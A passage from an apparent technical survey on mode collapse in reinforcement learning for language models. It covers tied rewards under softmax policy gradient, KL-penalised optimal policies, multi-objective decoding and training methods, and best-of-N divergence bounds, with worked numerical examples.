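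Their assumption that no two outputs on the list have the same mean reward is stronger than assuming a single best output, because even a tie between two bad outputs violates it. The reason for it is that when the squared gradient length, $\sum_y p(y)^2[s(y)-V]^2$, reaches zero, every output that still has probability must score exactly $V$. If there are no ties, only one output can be left, and the proof then has to rule out every output except the best. Ties would also let the policy settle on a mixture of equally bad outputs, and the proof would have to exclude all such mixtures.

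Ties also break the proof's bound on noise. The proof bounds the average squared length of the sampled gradient by a constant times the length of the true gradient, so the noise shrinks as the true gradient does. Suppose that two outputs both score 1 and the policy produces each half the time. The true gradient is zero, but sampling the first output still raises its logit by half the step size and lowers the other's by the same amount, so no constant makes the bound hold.

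Near-ties are allowed but expensive. The step size in the proof is

$$\eta=\frac{\Delta^2}{40\,K^{3/2}R_{\max}^3},$$

where $\Delta$ is the smallest difference between any two mean rewards and $R_{\max}$ is the largest possible size of a reward. With the four outputs, $R_{\max}=1$ and weights of 0.6 and 0.4, $\Delta$ is 0.06 and the step size is about $10^{-5}$. At 0.51 and 0.49, $\Delta$ is 0.006 and the step size is about $10^{-7}$. At equal weights it is zero. Such tiny steps are unnecessary for convergence itself, since *Small steps no more* (2025) proves that the algorithm almost surely reaches a globally optimal policy at any constant learning rate.

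The 2023 paper by Mei and colleagues sketches how to remove the no-ties assumption. If two outputs have the same reward, above the policy's average, and the first is more likely, an update that equals its own expected value multiplies the ratio of their probabilities by

$$e^{\eta\,(p_1-p_2)(s_1-V)},$$

which is greater than 1. The gap between them keeps growing until one has all the probability, which is the single-output limit that the proof wants. They leave the extension to random updates open. So the step that would simplify the convergence proof is also the one that makes the policy lose its variety.

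### Which tied output wins

To follow this in detail, let the steps become infinitely small, so that the logits move continuously along the exact gradient. For an output $i$ in the best set,

$$\frac{d}{dt}\,e^{-\theta_i}=-e^{-\theta_i}\,p_i\,(s^*-V)=-\frac{s^*-V}{Z},\qquad Z=\sum_z e^{\theta(z)}.$$

The right-hand side is the same for every output in the best set, so their values of $e^{-\theta_i}$ fall at the same speed and the differences between these values never change. The gradient components add up to zero, so the sum of the logits stays constant. As the logits of the worse outputs fall without limit, at least one best logit must rise without limit, which sends its $e^{-\theta_i}$ to zero. The most likely of the best outputs has the smallest $e^{-\theta_i}$, so its value goes to zero while the larger values stay above zero. The ratio of two probabilities is the inverse ratio of these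 values, so that output takes all the probability. If several of the best outputs tie for most likely at the start, they share the probability equally.

Suppose that outputs 1 and 2 both score 1 and start with probabilities of 0.5 and 0.3, while output 3 scores 0 and starts at 0.2. If we set each logit to the log of its probability, the values of $e^{-\theta}$ are 2, 3.33 and 5. The difference between the first two stays at 1.33 and the product of all three stays at 33.3, which is enough to calculate the whole path:

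| $e^{-\theta_1}$ | Output 1 | Output 2 | Output 3 (the value gap) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 50% | 30% | 20% |
| 1 | 66.7% | 28.6% | 4.7% |
| 0.5 | 77.7% | 21.2% | 1.1% |
| 0.1 | 93.4% | 6.5% | 0.04% |

Output 2 is exactly as good as output 1, but its probability slowly falls toward zero, mostly after the expected score has nearly stopped improving. For large $t$, the value gap is about $1/(2t)$, while output 2's probability is about $2.7/\sqrt t$. That probability falls to 1% only at about $t=70{,}000$, when the value gap is about 0.000007. Stopping training once the score levelled off would keep much more variety than continuing.

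The multiplicative update avoids this by multiplying each probability by $e^{\eta s(y)}$ and rescaling the results to sum to one. Tied outputs get the same factor, so their ratio stays fixed. In the example, their probabilities approach 62.5% and 37.5%, while the bad output's probability falls to zero exponentially fast. The update adds $\eta s(y)$ to each logit, without the factor $p(y)$. However, it needs the scores of all the outputs, and sampled versions can be less reliable. According to Mei and colleagues in 2023, earlier work showed that natural policy gradient, a sampled relative of this update, can settle on an inferior output unless it subtracts a baseline from the reward.

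### Whether the objective causes the collapse

Sinha, Elango and Liu (2026), in *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning*, blame the objective. They argue that maximising expected score makes mode collapse inevitable, whatever the exploration strategy or optimisation algorithm. Their theorem, for the same continuous softmax model, is

$$\frac{d}{dt}\log\frac{p_i}{p_j}=p_i\,(s_i-V)-p_j\,(s_j-V).$$

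If the scores are equal, this is $(p_i-p_j)(s_i-V)$, so a likelier output with an above-average score pulls ahead.

The theorem is correct, but it doesn't support the broader claim. The multiplicative update maximises the same expected score and leaves tied outputs in their original proportions. The collapse therefore comes from combining this objective with gradient steps on softmax logits. The paper's abstract gives a different law, in which the log-ratio of two outputs' probabilities changes in proportion to the difference in their rewards. That law describes the multiplicative update, under which outputs with equal rewards keep the same probability ratio.

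Sinha and colleagues also say that the ratios grow exponentially and that the initial values of $p_i(s_i-V)$ determine which output wins. Exponential growth would require $s_i-V$ to stay roughly constant, but it goes to zero as the policy improves. In the example above, the ratio grows only like $\sqrt t$. And when the scores differ, an output with a higher initial value of $p_i(s_i-V)$ can still lose. In the bad start from the 2020 paper, this value is about 0.038 for the output with score 0.9 and 0.009 for the best output, but the best output still wins.

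### Scaling rewards by inverse probability

Their proposed correction, inverse probability scaling, divides each output's reward by its current probability and treats that probability as a constant when taking the gradient. A rare output then gets a larger update on the few occasions when it appears, which cancels the factor $p(y)$. For nonnegative rewards $r_i$ with sum $R$, the logits follow

$$\frac{d\theta_i}{dt}=r_i-p_i\,R.$$

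This is zero when $p_i=r_i/R$, so the policy should produce outputs in proportion to their rewards. Sinha and colleagues prove that it converges to this distribution from any starting policy. In the three-output example, the first two outputs each end up with probability 1/2.

However, the method no longer maximises the expected score. At equal weights, A, B and C would each get about 27% of the probability, and D would get 18% even though it is worse. The expected score would be 0.564 instead of 0.60. Adding 1 to every score wouldn't change which policies maximise the expected score, but with this method it would raise D's share to about 23%. The method fits pass/fail rewards best, because failing outputs get zero reward and so no probability.

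To apply it, Sinha and colleagues modify Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which samples a group of outputs for the same prompt and compares each reward with the rest of the group. They estimate an output's probability by its frequency in the group and set a minimum value to prevent extreme weights. In a small test, two destinations on a grid had the same reward, but 35 paths led to one and only 7 to the other. Ordinary GRPO reached both early on, but then almost all its paths went to the destination with 35 possible paths. The modified version continued to reach both at similar frequencies, although it still used only a few of the paths to each.

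They also trained the language model Gemma-3 4B Instruct on HypoSpace, a benchmark in which several hypotheses fit the same observations and the full list of valid ones is known. The table shows the average percentage of valid hypotheses each trained model found over five runs. FlowRL is an existing method for matching a distribution based on rewards.

| Task | GRPO | FlowRL | GRPO with inverse probability scaling |
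|---|---|---|---|
| Causal graphs | 16.0 | 12.8 | 43.9 |
| 3D structures | 31.6 | 26.9 | 90.0 |
| Boolean expressions | 9.5 | 10.7 | 60.7 |

In a drug-design test, the method found 7,371 distinct molecules with a reward above 0.80, while the existing method, REINVENT, found 5,695. In a harder version that allowed only certain chemical reactions, it found 1,478 and REINVENT found 1.

These large improvements make it plausible that weighting by frequency causes much of the collapse. But the results are sensitive to settings. On causal graphs, the recovery rate ranged from 17.6% to 43.9% depending on the group size and the minimum probability, with no steady trend. The table above shows the result from the best of these settings.

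The HypoSpace tasks also suit the method unusually well, because a program can recognise when two answers express the same hypothesis and count them together. In open-ended writing, every text in a group is likely to be different, so each would have the same estimated frequency. Dividing by that frequency would scale all the rewards equally, without favouring rare answers. To use the method there, a developer would first need a rule for which texts count as the same answer.

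### How sampling noise separates equal outputs

If two outputs earn the same reward and start with the same probability, exact gradient updates keep their probabilities equal, but updates based on samples can make them unequal. *Benefits and Pitfalls of Reinforcement Learning for Language Model Planning* (Wang, Shen and colleagues, 2025) shows this for a model that has to find a path through a network of nodes, with a reward of 1 for a valid path, 0 for an invalid one, and no KL penalty.

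The paper assumes that the model's logits depend only on the target node and the current node, so each such pair has its own list of possible next nodes. It proves that once the model has ruled out all invalid next nodes, the expected KL divergence from the uniform distribution over valid ones to the model's distribution never decreases. Sampling a valid node raises its logit and lowers the others, and these changes cancel on average. Because the divergence is a convex function of the logits, random changes that average zero cannot lower its expected value.

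Suppose two valid outputs each have a probability of 50%, and each update uses one sample. The first update moves the difference between their logits up or down by $\eta$. For small steps, a diffusion approximation gives an average of about $59/\eta^2$ updates until one output first reaches 99%, or about 5,900 updates when $\eta=0.1$. Which output reaches 99% first is random, and later samples can reverse the outcome.

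This drift depends on rewarding a valid output even when every output is valid. If we then subtracted 1 from every reward, every output would have a reward of zero and the updates would stop. A baseline equal to the policy's average score therefore stops the drift between tied outputs at 100% accuracy, as long as the scores have no noise. It doesn't restore variety that the policy lost earlier.

Wang and colleagues tested their theory on a one-layer transformer trained to find paths in a random graph with 100 nodes. Without a KL penalty, training accuracy reached 100%, but the number of distinct correct paths in 100 samples kept falling until the model produced only one path for each pair of start and target nodes. Accuracy on new pairs also fell as this diversity disappeared.

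Q-learning, the comparison method, fits each logit to an estimate of future reward instead of raising the logits of successful samples. With rewards for individual steps, the logit of every valid next node approaches 1, and the model can still choose among them. But with a reward only for the finished path, Q-learning ended with an accuracy close to zero.

### From a list to a neural network

In a neural network, changing a parameter to make one output more likely also changes others. Let $M(y,z)$ be the inner product of the parameter gradients of the logits of $y$ and $z$. It measures how much a step that raises $z$'s logit also raises $y$'s. Under exact gradient flow,

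$$\frac{d\theta(y)}{dt}=\sum_z M(y,z)\,p(z)\,[s(z)-V].$$

For a fixed list of answers, $M(y,z)$ is 1 when $y=z$ and 0 otherwise. If two tied paraphrases have the same values of $M$ with every output, their logits change at the same rate, so the ratio of their probabilities stays fixed. If parameter changes affect the two paraphrases in only partly the same way, the gap between their logits usually grows, but the paraphrase that starts out more likely does not necessarily end up more likely.

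In the three-output example, the gradient terms $p(z)[s(z)-V]$ start at 0.10, 0.06 and −0.16. Suppose $M$ is 0.5 between output 1 and the bad output 3, and is otherwise the same as for the list. Output 1's logit then rises at a rate of $0.10-0.5\times0.16=0.02$, while output 2's rises at 0.06. Output 2 starts to catch up with output 1 because lowering the probability of the bad output also slows the rise of output 1's logit.

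The bound for near-optimal sets needs a similar change. The squared length of the gradient in parameter space is at least the smallest eigenvalue of $M$ times the squared length of the gradient in the list model. But a language model has far more possible outputs than parameters, so this eigenvalue is zero, and so is the lower bound. Proving convergence for a real network therefore requires a further assumption about how the outputs' gradients combine.

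Language models also write one token at a time, and convergence could be very slow even with a separate logit for every next token after every possible beginning. The 2020 paper by Mei and colleagues extends the $1/t$ rate to problems with several steps, but it assumes that training starts from every possible state with some positive probability, whereas language model training normally starts from the prompt alone. *Global Convergence of Policy Gradient Methods in Reinforcement Learning, Games and Control* describes problems in which exact softmax policy gradient takes exponentially many steps just to bring the value gap below a constant.

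The transformer and Gemma experiments show that policies with shared parameters can lose equally good outputs, as the list model predicts. Both experiments measured how many valid outputs the trained model produced, so they don't show whether the output that was most likely before training became dominant.

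## Training with a KL penalty: one optimal policy, many good outputs

Without a KL penalty, gradient training on a fixed list usually drifts towards just one of several tied outputs. With a penalty, there is exactly one optimal policy, and it produces tied outputs in the same proportions as the reference model. But if the penalty is weak, even a small difference in score makes the optimal policy put almost all its probability on the top-scoring output.

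### The formula and why the optimum is unique

Take one prompt with finitely many possible outputs, each of which the reference model writes with some positive probability. (An output that it never writes would incur an infinite penalty.) Define the policy

$$p^*(y)=\frac{p_{\text{ref}}(y)\,e^{s(y)/\beta}}{Z},\qquad Z=\sum_z p_{\text{ref}}(z)\,e^{s(z)/\beta}.$$

Taking logarithms and rearranging gives $s(y)=\beta\log[p^*(y)/p_{\text{ref}}(y)]+\beta\log Z$. If we substitute this for the score in the penalised objective, the terms with $p_{\text{ref}}$ cancel, and for every policy $p$

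$$V(p)-\beta\,\mathrm{KL}(p\,\|\,p_{\text{ref}})=\beta\log Z-\beta\,\mathrm{KL}(p\,\|\,p^*).$$

The first term on the right doesn't depend on $p$. The second is zero when $p=p^*$ and negative for every other policy, so $p^*$ is the only optimum. This holds whether or not any scores are equal. Tomihari and Sato (2026) give the same formula in *Power Distribution Bridges Sampling, Self-Reward RL, and Self-Distillation* and use this identity for a model whose score is its own log-probability.

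The constant $Z$ is a sum over all possible outputs, which nobody can compute for a language model, but it cancels when we compare two outputs:

$$\frac{p^*(y_1)}{p^*(y_2)}=\frac{p_{\text{ref}}(y_1)}{p_{\text{ref}}(y_2)}\;e^{[s(y_1)-s(y_2)]/\beta}.$$

If the two outputs tie, the last factor is 1, so the ratio of their probabilities is the same as in the reference model for every $\beta$. If one output scores 0.1 higher, the factor is about 7.4 at $\beta=0.05$ and about 22,000 at $\beta=0.01$. Differences much smaller than $\beta$ therefore have little effect, while a difference many times larger than $\beta$ nearly eliminates the lower-scoring output unless the reference model strongly favours it.

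As $\beta$ approaches zero, the optimal policy's probability on every output below the highest score falls to zero. Outputs tied for the highest score keep the same relative probabilities as in the reference model, so the limit is the reference model restricted to those outputs. If only one output has the highest score, the limiting policy always produces it.

In the four-output example, suppose that the reference model writes A, B, C and D with probabilities of 0.5, 0.2, 0.2 and 0.1. The optimal policies are:

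| Output | Reference | Equal weights, β = 0.1 | Equal weights, β = 0.01 | Weights 0.6 and 0.4, β = 0.1 | Weights 0.6 and 0.4, β = 0.01 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 50% | 55% | 56% | 74% | 99.9% |
| B | 20% | 22% | 22% | 9% | below 0.001% |
| C | 20% | 22% | 22% | 16% | 0.1% |
| D | 10% | 1% | below 0.001% | 1% | below 0.001% |

At equal weights, lowering $\beta$ removes only D. At weights of 0.6 and 0.4, it also removes B and C. At weights of 0.51 and 0.49, A leads C by only 0.006. With $\beta=0.1$, this margin raises the ratio of A to C by 6%, so the policy is close to the one for an exact tie. With $\beta=0.001$, the same margin multiplies the ratio by about 400.

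### A guarantee from the whole near-optimal set

The optimal policy $p^*$ gives up some score to stay close to the reference model. To bound this loss, let $N$ be the near-optimal set at tolerance $\delta$, and let $P=p_{\text{ref}}(N)$ be the probability that the reference model produces an output in $N$. We compare $p^*$ with a simpler policy $q$, the reference model restricted to $N$.

Every output of $q$ scores at least $s^*-\delta$, where $s^*$ is the highest score. Restricting to $N$ divides each remaining probability by $P$, so the KL divergence of $q$ from the reference model is exactly $\log(1/P)$. The penalised objective of $q$ is therefore at least $s^*-\delta-\beta\log(1/P)$. The optimal policy does at least as well, and its expected score is no lower than its penalised objective, because the penalty is never negative. Hence

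$$s^*-V(p^*)\;\le\;\delta+\beta\log\frac{1}{P}.$$

With equal weights and $\beta=0.1$, the best set has reference probability 0.9, which gives a bound of 0.011. The true value gap is 0.003. If we used only A, which has reference probability 0.5, the bound would be 0.069.

The difference is far larger for long outputs. A response of 100 tokens, each with a probability of 0.4, has a probability of about $10^{-40}$. With $\beta=0.05$ and scores between 0 and 1, the bound on the value gap based on that one response is $0.05\times92.1=4.6$. This bound is uninformative because no policy can have a gap above 1. But if $10^{38}$ such responses are all within $\delta$ of the best, their total probability is 0.01, and the bound is $\delta+0.23$.

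The first bound fails because of a limit on the optimal policy itself, not just because the proof is crude. With scores between 0 and 1, weighting by $e^{s/\beta}$ can raise one output's probability relative to another's by at most a factor of $e^{20}$, or about 500 million. The optimal policy therefore gives the response a probability below $10^{-31}$, even if no other output scores as high, so the policy's expected score has to come from other outputs.

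A similar comparison limits how often the optimal policy produces much worse outputs. Outputs that score at least $t$ below the near-optimal threshold $s^*-\delta$ contribute at most $e^{(s^*-\delta-t)/\beta}$ to $Z$, while the near-optimal set contributes at least $P\,e^{(s^*-\delta)/\beta}$. The total probability of these worse outputs is therefore at most $e^{-t/\beta}/P$. With $P=0.01$, $\beta=0.05$ and $t=0.5$, this bound is below half a percent.

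A developer can also estimate $P$ directly if the highest possible score is known, such as the score when every check passes. The estimate is the share of the reference model's samples that score within $\delta$ of that maximum. At $P=0.01$, about ten in a thousand samples would do so.

### Combining models trained for different rewards

Multi-objective methods use the formula to avoid a new training run for every choice of weights. Suppose that developers have trained one model per reward, all from the same reference model and with the same $\beta$, and that each has reached its optimum $p_i\propto p_{\text{ref}}\,e^{r_i/\beta}$. With weights that add up to one,

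$$\prod_i p_i(y)^{w_i}\;\propto\;p_{\text{ref}}(y)\,e^{\sum_i w_i r_i(y)/\beta}.$$

So the optimal policy for the weighted sum of rewards is a weighted product of the separate policies, rescaled to sum to one. In the example with $\beta=0.1$, the model trained only for helpfulness writes A 98% of the time, and the one trained only for brevity writes B 94% of the time. Their equal-weight product gives back 55%, 22%, 22% and 1%. Choosing one of the two models at random for each answer would produce the compromise C only about 3% of the time.

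*Decoding-Time Language Model Alignment with Multiple Objectives* (Shi, Chen and colleagues, 2024) turns this into a text-generation method, multi-objective decoding (MOD). For each possible next token, MOD raises each model's probability to the power of that model's weight $w_i$ and multiplies the results. It then picks the token with the highest product. A user can change the weights without retraining, though all the models must be in memory. A more general version covers other penalties that also give a one-to-one relation between rewards and optimal policies.

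Because MOD picks the most likely token instead of sampling, it doesn't reproduce the optimal policy's variety. It is meant to find the single output with the largest $p_{\text{ref}}(y)\,e^{s(y)/\beta}$, so if several outputs tie for the highest score, it favors the one with the highest probability under the reference model. With equal weights, that output is A. It stays A as long as the weight on helpfulness is above about 0.42 and is B below that. It isn't C at any weight.

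Choosing tokens one at a time can also miss the output with the largest product. Suppose two models both start with token $u$ 60% of the time and $v$ 40% of the time. After $u$, the first model writes $a$ with probability 99% and $b$ with probability 1%, and the second model has these probabilities reversed. After $v$, both always write $c$. At equal weights, MOD starts with $u$, but the best response starting with $u$ has a product of $0.6\times\sqrt{0.99\times0.01}\approx0.06$, while $vc$ has 0.4. Shi and colleagues prove their optimality result for whole responses and describe the token-by-token search as an approximation that loses little performance.

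Experiments support MOD as a method that takes little compute. With helpfulness, harmlessness and humour weighted equally, it improved the overall reward by 12.8% over merging the models' parameters. It usually did better than merging on other tasks too, but it did worse than a model retrained on the combined reward at balancing harmlessness and humour.

### Training directly on preferences

*Beyond One-Preference-Fits-All Alignment* (Zhou, Liu and colleagues, 2023) uses the same formula in the opposite direction. Its method, MODPO, extends direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains a language model on pairs of responses that people have compared, without a reinforcement-learning stage.

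MODPO needs comparisons for one objective, $k$, and reward models for the others. It assumes that people prefer $y_1$ to $y_2$ with probability $\sigma(r_k(y_1)-r_k(y_2))$, where $\sigma(z)=1/(1+e^{-z})$. The formula for the optimal policy expresses the weighted sum of rewards through $\log(p/p_{\text{ref}})$. Solving it for $r_k$ and subtracting gives

$$r_k(y_1)-r_k(y_2)=\frac{1}{w_k}\left[\beta\log\frac{p(y_1)}{p_{\text{ref}}(y_1)}-\beta\log\frac{p(y_2)}{p_{\text{ref}}(y_2)}-\sum_{i\ne k}w_i\,\big(r_i(y_1)-r_i(y_2)\big)\right].$$

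The constant $Z$ cancels. MODPO applies $\sigma$ to the right-hand side and adjusts the policy to make the recorded preferences as likely as possible.

The method handles ties correctly even when people prefer one of the outputs. In the example, A is 0.6 more helpful than B, and B is 0.6 briefer. People asked only about helpfulness choose A with probability $\sigma(0.6)$, or about 65%. At equal weights, the brevity term accounts for this whole preference, so the best fit keeps the ratio of A's probability to B's the same as in the reference model.

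In theory, MODPO has the same optimal solution as multi-objective RLHF if the reward models are accurate and there are enough comparisons to determine the ratios between outputs. Zhou and colleagues report that it matched or outperformed existing methods on safety and long-form question answering, using a third of the computation of multi-objective RLHF. MODPO still requires a training run for each set of weights.

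### Covering every weighting with a few policies

Kim and colleagues instead ask which weights are worth training for. For a fixed policy, the penalised objective changes linearly with the weights. The best attainable value is the maximum over all policies, so it is convex in the weights. Between two weightings, it can't rise above the straight line joining their best values. Their algorithm, PALM, uses this bound to certify that a policy is good enough at weights no model was trained on.

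We can see how with the four outputs if we leave out the penalty. Suppose that training at a helpfulness weight of 0 produces a policy that always writes B, and training at a weight of 1 produces one that always writes A, each scoring 0.9. At equal weights, convexity allows a best value of up to 0.9, but both policies score only 0.6, so PALM trains a third policy there and finds that 0.6 is the best possible score. Convexity now limits the best value between weights 0 and 0.5 to a line falling from 0.9 to 0.6, and the policy that always writes B already scores exactly that. The same is true of the policy that always writes A between weights 0.5 and 1. One of these two policies is therefore optimal at every weighting, and PALM can discard the one it trained at equal weights.

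At equal weights, the third training run could have returned A, B, C or any mixture of them. The conclusion would be the same, because the certificate uses only the best value.

The full algorithm lays a grid over the possible weights, trains only where existing policies don't yet have a certificate, and then removes redundant policies. For $M$ rewards and chosen parameters $\mu$ and $\alpha$ between 0 and 1, the theorem guarantees that for every weighting $w$, some policy in the portfolio reaches at least

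$$(1-2\mu)\,\mathrm{opt}(w)-3M\alpha R_{\max}-2\mu f_{\max},$$

where $\mathrm{opt}(w)$ is the best attainable value (assumed nonnegative), $R_{\max}$ is the largest possible sum of the absolute expected rewards and $f_{\max}$ is the largest possible penalty. The portfolio contains at most $M\,(2+\frac{6}{\mu}\log\frac1\alpha)^{M-1}$ policies.

This guarantee is weak at practical sizes. With $\mu=0.1$ and $\alpha=0.01$, it allows a 20% loss plus the fixed terms, and up to 556 policies for two rewards or about 86 million for four. The experiments needed far fewer:

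| Task | Rewards | Grid weightings | Policies optimised | Policies kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics problems | 2 | 13 | 6–13 | 3 |
| Safety | 2 | 25 | 8 | 4 |
| Helpful assistant | 3 | 61 | 14 | 6 |
| HelpSteer | 4 | 14,911 | 11–12 | 5 |

Kim and colleagues used full training with $\beta=0.01$ for the mathematics problems, MOD for the next two tasks, and training without a KL penalty for HelpSteer. At the same final size, PALM's portfolios generally had smaller worst-case gaps than portfolios built from evenly spaced or random weights, with a few exceptions among small portfolios. PALM optimised more policies before choosing which to keep, so the comparison favours it when deploying models costs more than training them.

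Evenly spaced weights can waste policies by producing ones that give nearly the same response. For the prompt "Is it wrong to kill rabbits for fun?", the response at equal weights was almost identical to the response at one extreme. PALM's third choice, with weights of about 0.70 and 0.30, gave an answer that differed from both extremes.

### Whether the penalty preserves variety

Many researchers treat the penalty as a protection against mode collapse. Zhou and colleagues call it "crucial for maintaining generation diversity". *Auto-Rubric as Reward* (2026) gives the same reason for using it in image generation ($\beta = 0.01$) and image editing ($\beta = 0.02$). *Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* (2025) offers a proof that if the reference model gives every option a positive probability, the unique optimal policy does too, and therefore cannot collapse onto one option or a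 few.

GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues (2025), in *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse*, argue that the optimal policy itself often lacks variety, so better optimisation wouldn't help. They count a policy as varied only if it gives every high-reward output a high probability. A positive probability isn't enough, because it can be too small for the output ever to appear in practice. With $\beta=0.001$, which they describe as a common setting, a reward lead of 0.1 multiplies the ratio of two outputs' probabilities by more than $10^{43}$.

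When correct answers have equal rewards, their objection is instead that the penalty preserves the ratio between the answers' probabilities under the reference model. A correct answer that was 15 times rarer than another stays 15 times rarer, whatever the value of $\beta$.

If a rarer output has the higher reward, the two become equally likely at one particular strength,

$$\beta=\frac{s(y_2)-s(y_1)}{\log p_{\text{ref}}(y_1)-\log p_{\text{ref}}(y_2)}.$$

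In a simulation with 100 possible outputs, two groups of outputs had rewards of 0.75 and 1.0, and the higher-reward group was rarer. The formula predicted that the policy's preference would switch between the groups at $\beta\approx0.132$, and the trained policy's preference switched between $\beta=0.15$ and $\beta=0.10$.

GX-Chen and colleagues also reject a common remedy, reversing the direction of the KL divergence. This forward version averages $\log[p_{\text{ref}}(y)/p(y)]$ over the reference model's outputs instead of the policy's. It is often said to cover all modes, while the usual penalty is said to seek a single one. The forward version's optimum is $\beta\,p_{\text{ref}}(y)/(\Lambda-s(y))$, with $\Lambda$ set so that the probabilities sum to one. Outputs with equal scores again keep their reference ratio. In the four-output example at equal weights and $\beta=0.1$, the forward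 version gives about 54%, 21%, 21% and 3%, nearly the same as the usual penalty.

Their correction, Mode Anchored Reward Augmentation (MARA), changes the rewards of all outputs that reach a threshold $\tau$. It picks an anchor $z$, the output among them that the reference model finds most likely, and replaces each of their scores with

$$s(z)+\beta\,[\log p_{\text{ref}}(z)-\log p_{\text{ref}}(y)].$$

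The extra reward for rare outputs cancels the effect of the reference model's probabilities, so the optimal policy produces all outputs above the threshold equally often. In the example with weights of 0.6 and 0.4, $\beta=0.1$ and $\tau=0.5$, MARA leaves A's score at 0.66 and raises those of B and C to 0.75. The optimal policy produces each output about 33% of the time. Its value gap on the original scores rises from 0.023 to 0.061 because score differences above the threshold no longer affect how often it produces each output.

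MARA also weakens the penalty's protection against errors in the reward. If a reward model mistakenly gives a garbled text a score above $\tau$, the optimal policy under MARA produces it as often as any good answer. Under the ordinary penalty, the text's tiny reference probability would normally keep it rare. In practice, a policy that starts from the reference model may never sample such a text, but MARA is still safest when a program can check the answers.

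In their simplest experiment, they asked Qwen2.5-3B to produce 1 or 2 at random and rewarded either answer equally. With the ordinary penalty, all but one of the runs ended up giving only one answer, usually 1, which the original model already favoured. With MARA, many runs produced both about equally often and were just as accurate.

The formula explains only part of this result. If the original model wrote 1 three times as often as 2, the optimal policy would still write 2 a quarter of the time, at every $\beta$. A complete collapse would follow only if the original model very rarely wrote 2, and a run that settled on 2 would contradict the formula. Sampling probably contributed by causing drift between tied outputs. In the abstract of its 2026 conference version, *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse* nevertheless attributes the collapse to the objective,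 regardless of the optimisation algorithm.

The gains were smaller on less artificial tasks. GX-Chen and colleagues trained Qwen3-1.7B on user prompts with one reward model, then tested it on new creative prompts with a different reward model. RLOO is a policy-gradient method that compares each sample's reward with the average reward of the other samples.

| Model | Reward on new prompts | Distinct kinds of answer | Semantic diversity |
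|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 1.17 | 4.01 | 0.220 |
| GRPO | 1.32 | 3.96 | 0.193 |
| RLOO | 1.28 | 3.88 | 0.192 |
| MARA, usual KL | 1.45 | 4.14 | 0.186 |
| MARA, forward KL | 1.60 | 4.62 | 0.193 |

The standard errors for distinct answers are about 0.25, so only the forward version shows a clear gain on that measure. Neither version restores the semantic diversity of the original model. In two drug-design tasks, MARA found 4% to 12% more high-reward molecules than REINVENT on average, but the error ranges overlapped in most comparisons.

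The two views therefore agree about exact ties more than their titles suggest. Training without the penalty may lose the reference model's variety among equally good outputs. The penalty preserves that variety but never adds to it. For outputs that nearly tie, the outcome depends on how their score differences compare with $\beta$. A learned reward model rarely gives two paraphrases exactly the same score. If its errors are around 0.1, they can determine which paraphrase the trained model produces at $\beta=0.01$.

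A score that depends on the reference probability also breaks ties. Tomihari and Sato study the extreme case where the score is the reference model's log-probability. The optimal policy is then proportional to $p_{\text{ref}}^{\,1+1/\beta}$. At $\beta=0.5$, an output that was 2.5 times as likely as another becomes about 16 times as likely. Human raters who prefer typical text can have a similar but milder effect.

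According to Sinha and colleagues, maximising expected score causes collapse and the penalty only counteracts it, so $\beta$ needs careful tuning. They argue that with their inverse probability scaling, the penalty no longer has to prevent collapse and only sets how closely the policy follows the reference model.

All these formulas assume that the model can represent the optimal policy. *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning* (2026) examines pass/fail rewards when this assumption fails. Suppose that the model can reach only two policies. One gives varied answers, of which 98% are valid, at a KL divergence of 2 from the reference model. The other always gives the same valid answer, at a divergence of 10. The penalised objectives are $0.98-2\beta$ and $1-10\beta$, so the repetitive policy scores higher whenever $\beta$ is below 0.0025. The reference model restricted to valid answers would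 score higher than both, but this model can't represent it. A small $\beta$ can therefore make the model collapse onto one answer even when all valid answers earn the same reward, although the paper presents this as a qualitative prediction.

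## Choosing the best of N samples when scores tie

Developers can also get higher-scoring outputs without any training by using best-of-N selection, which draws N outputs independently from the reference model, scores each with the combined reward, and returns the highest-scoring one. If several outputs share the highest score, a tie-breaking rule decides among them. Ties make a widely used formula for the distance from the reference model inaccurate, and the tie-breaking rule can change what users see without changing the score. Ties don't make it harder to find a high-scoring output.

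Best-of-N uses only the ranking of the scores, so a lead of 0.000001 counts as much as a lead of 0.5. The KL-penalised optimum also depends on the size of the lead. *Asymptotics of Language Model Alignment* (2024) proves, however, that under simplifying assumptions the two become nearly equivalent for long outputs.

### Why the distance formula is only an upper bound

Many papers state that the KL divergence of best-of-N from the reference model is $\log N-(N-1)/N$. *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy* (Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues, 2024) proves that this expression is only an upper bound.

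Let $F(y)$ be the probability that a sample from the reference model scores no higher than $y$, and let $F^-(y)$ be the probability that it scores strictly lower. All N samples score no higher than $y$ with probability $F(y)^N$, and all score lower with probability $F^-(y)^N$. The difference,

$$F(y)^N-F^-(y)^N,$$

is the probability that the highest score among the samples equals the score of $y$. If no other output has that score, it is also the probability that best-of-N returns $y$. This is the step that needs distinct scores. When outputs tie, the difference is their combined probability. Random tie-breaking divides it among them in proportion to their reference probabilities.

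For N greater than 1, the familiar formula for the KL divergence between best-of-N and the reference model is exact only if no single output has positive probability. The outputs can be arranged by score along the interval from 0 to 1, each covering a stretch as long as its reference probability. Sampling from the reference model then amounts to picking a uniformly random point, and best-of-N picks the rightmost of N such points. The rightmost point has density $Nv^{N-1}$, whose KL divergence from the uniform density is exactly $\log N-(N-1)/N$. But the output identifies only the stretch containing the point, so the density is averaged over each stretch, which lowers the divergence when the stretch has positive length.

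For a finite list of outputs, the formula is not exact even when every output has a different score, because the same output can be sampled twice. It becomes exact only in the limit as the chance of two samples having the same score goes to zero. If ties are broken at random, tied outputs act like a single output with their combined probability, so the upper bound still holds but can be far too high.

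For example, suppose that the score is 1 for a pass and 0 for a fail, and that half of the reference model's outputs pass. With N = 4, best-of-N fails only when all four samples fail, so it succeeds with probability $1-0.5^4=0.9375$. The true distance is

$$0.9375\log\frac{0.9375}{0.5}+0.0625\log\frac{0.0625}{0.5}\approx0.46,$$

while the formula gives 0.64. At N = 100 the true distance is about 0.69, close to its limit of $\log 2$, but the formula gives 3.62.

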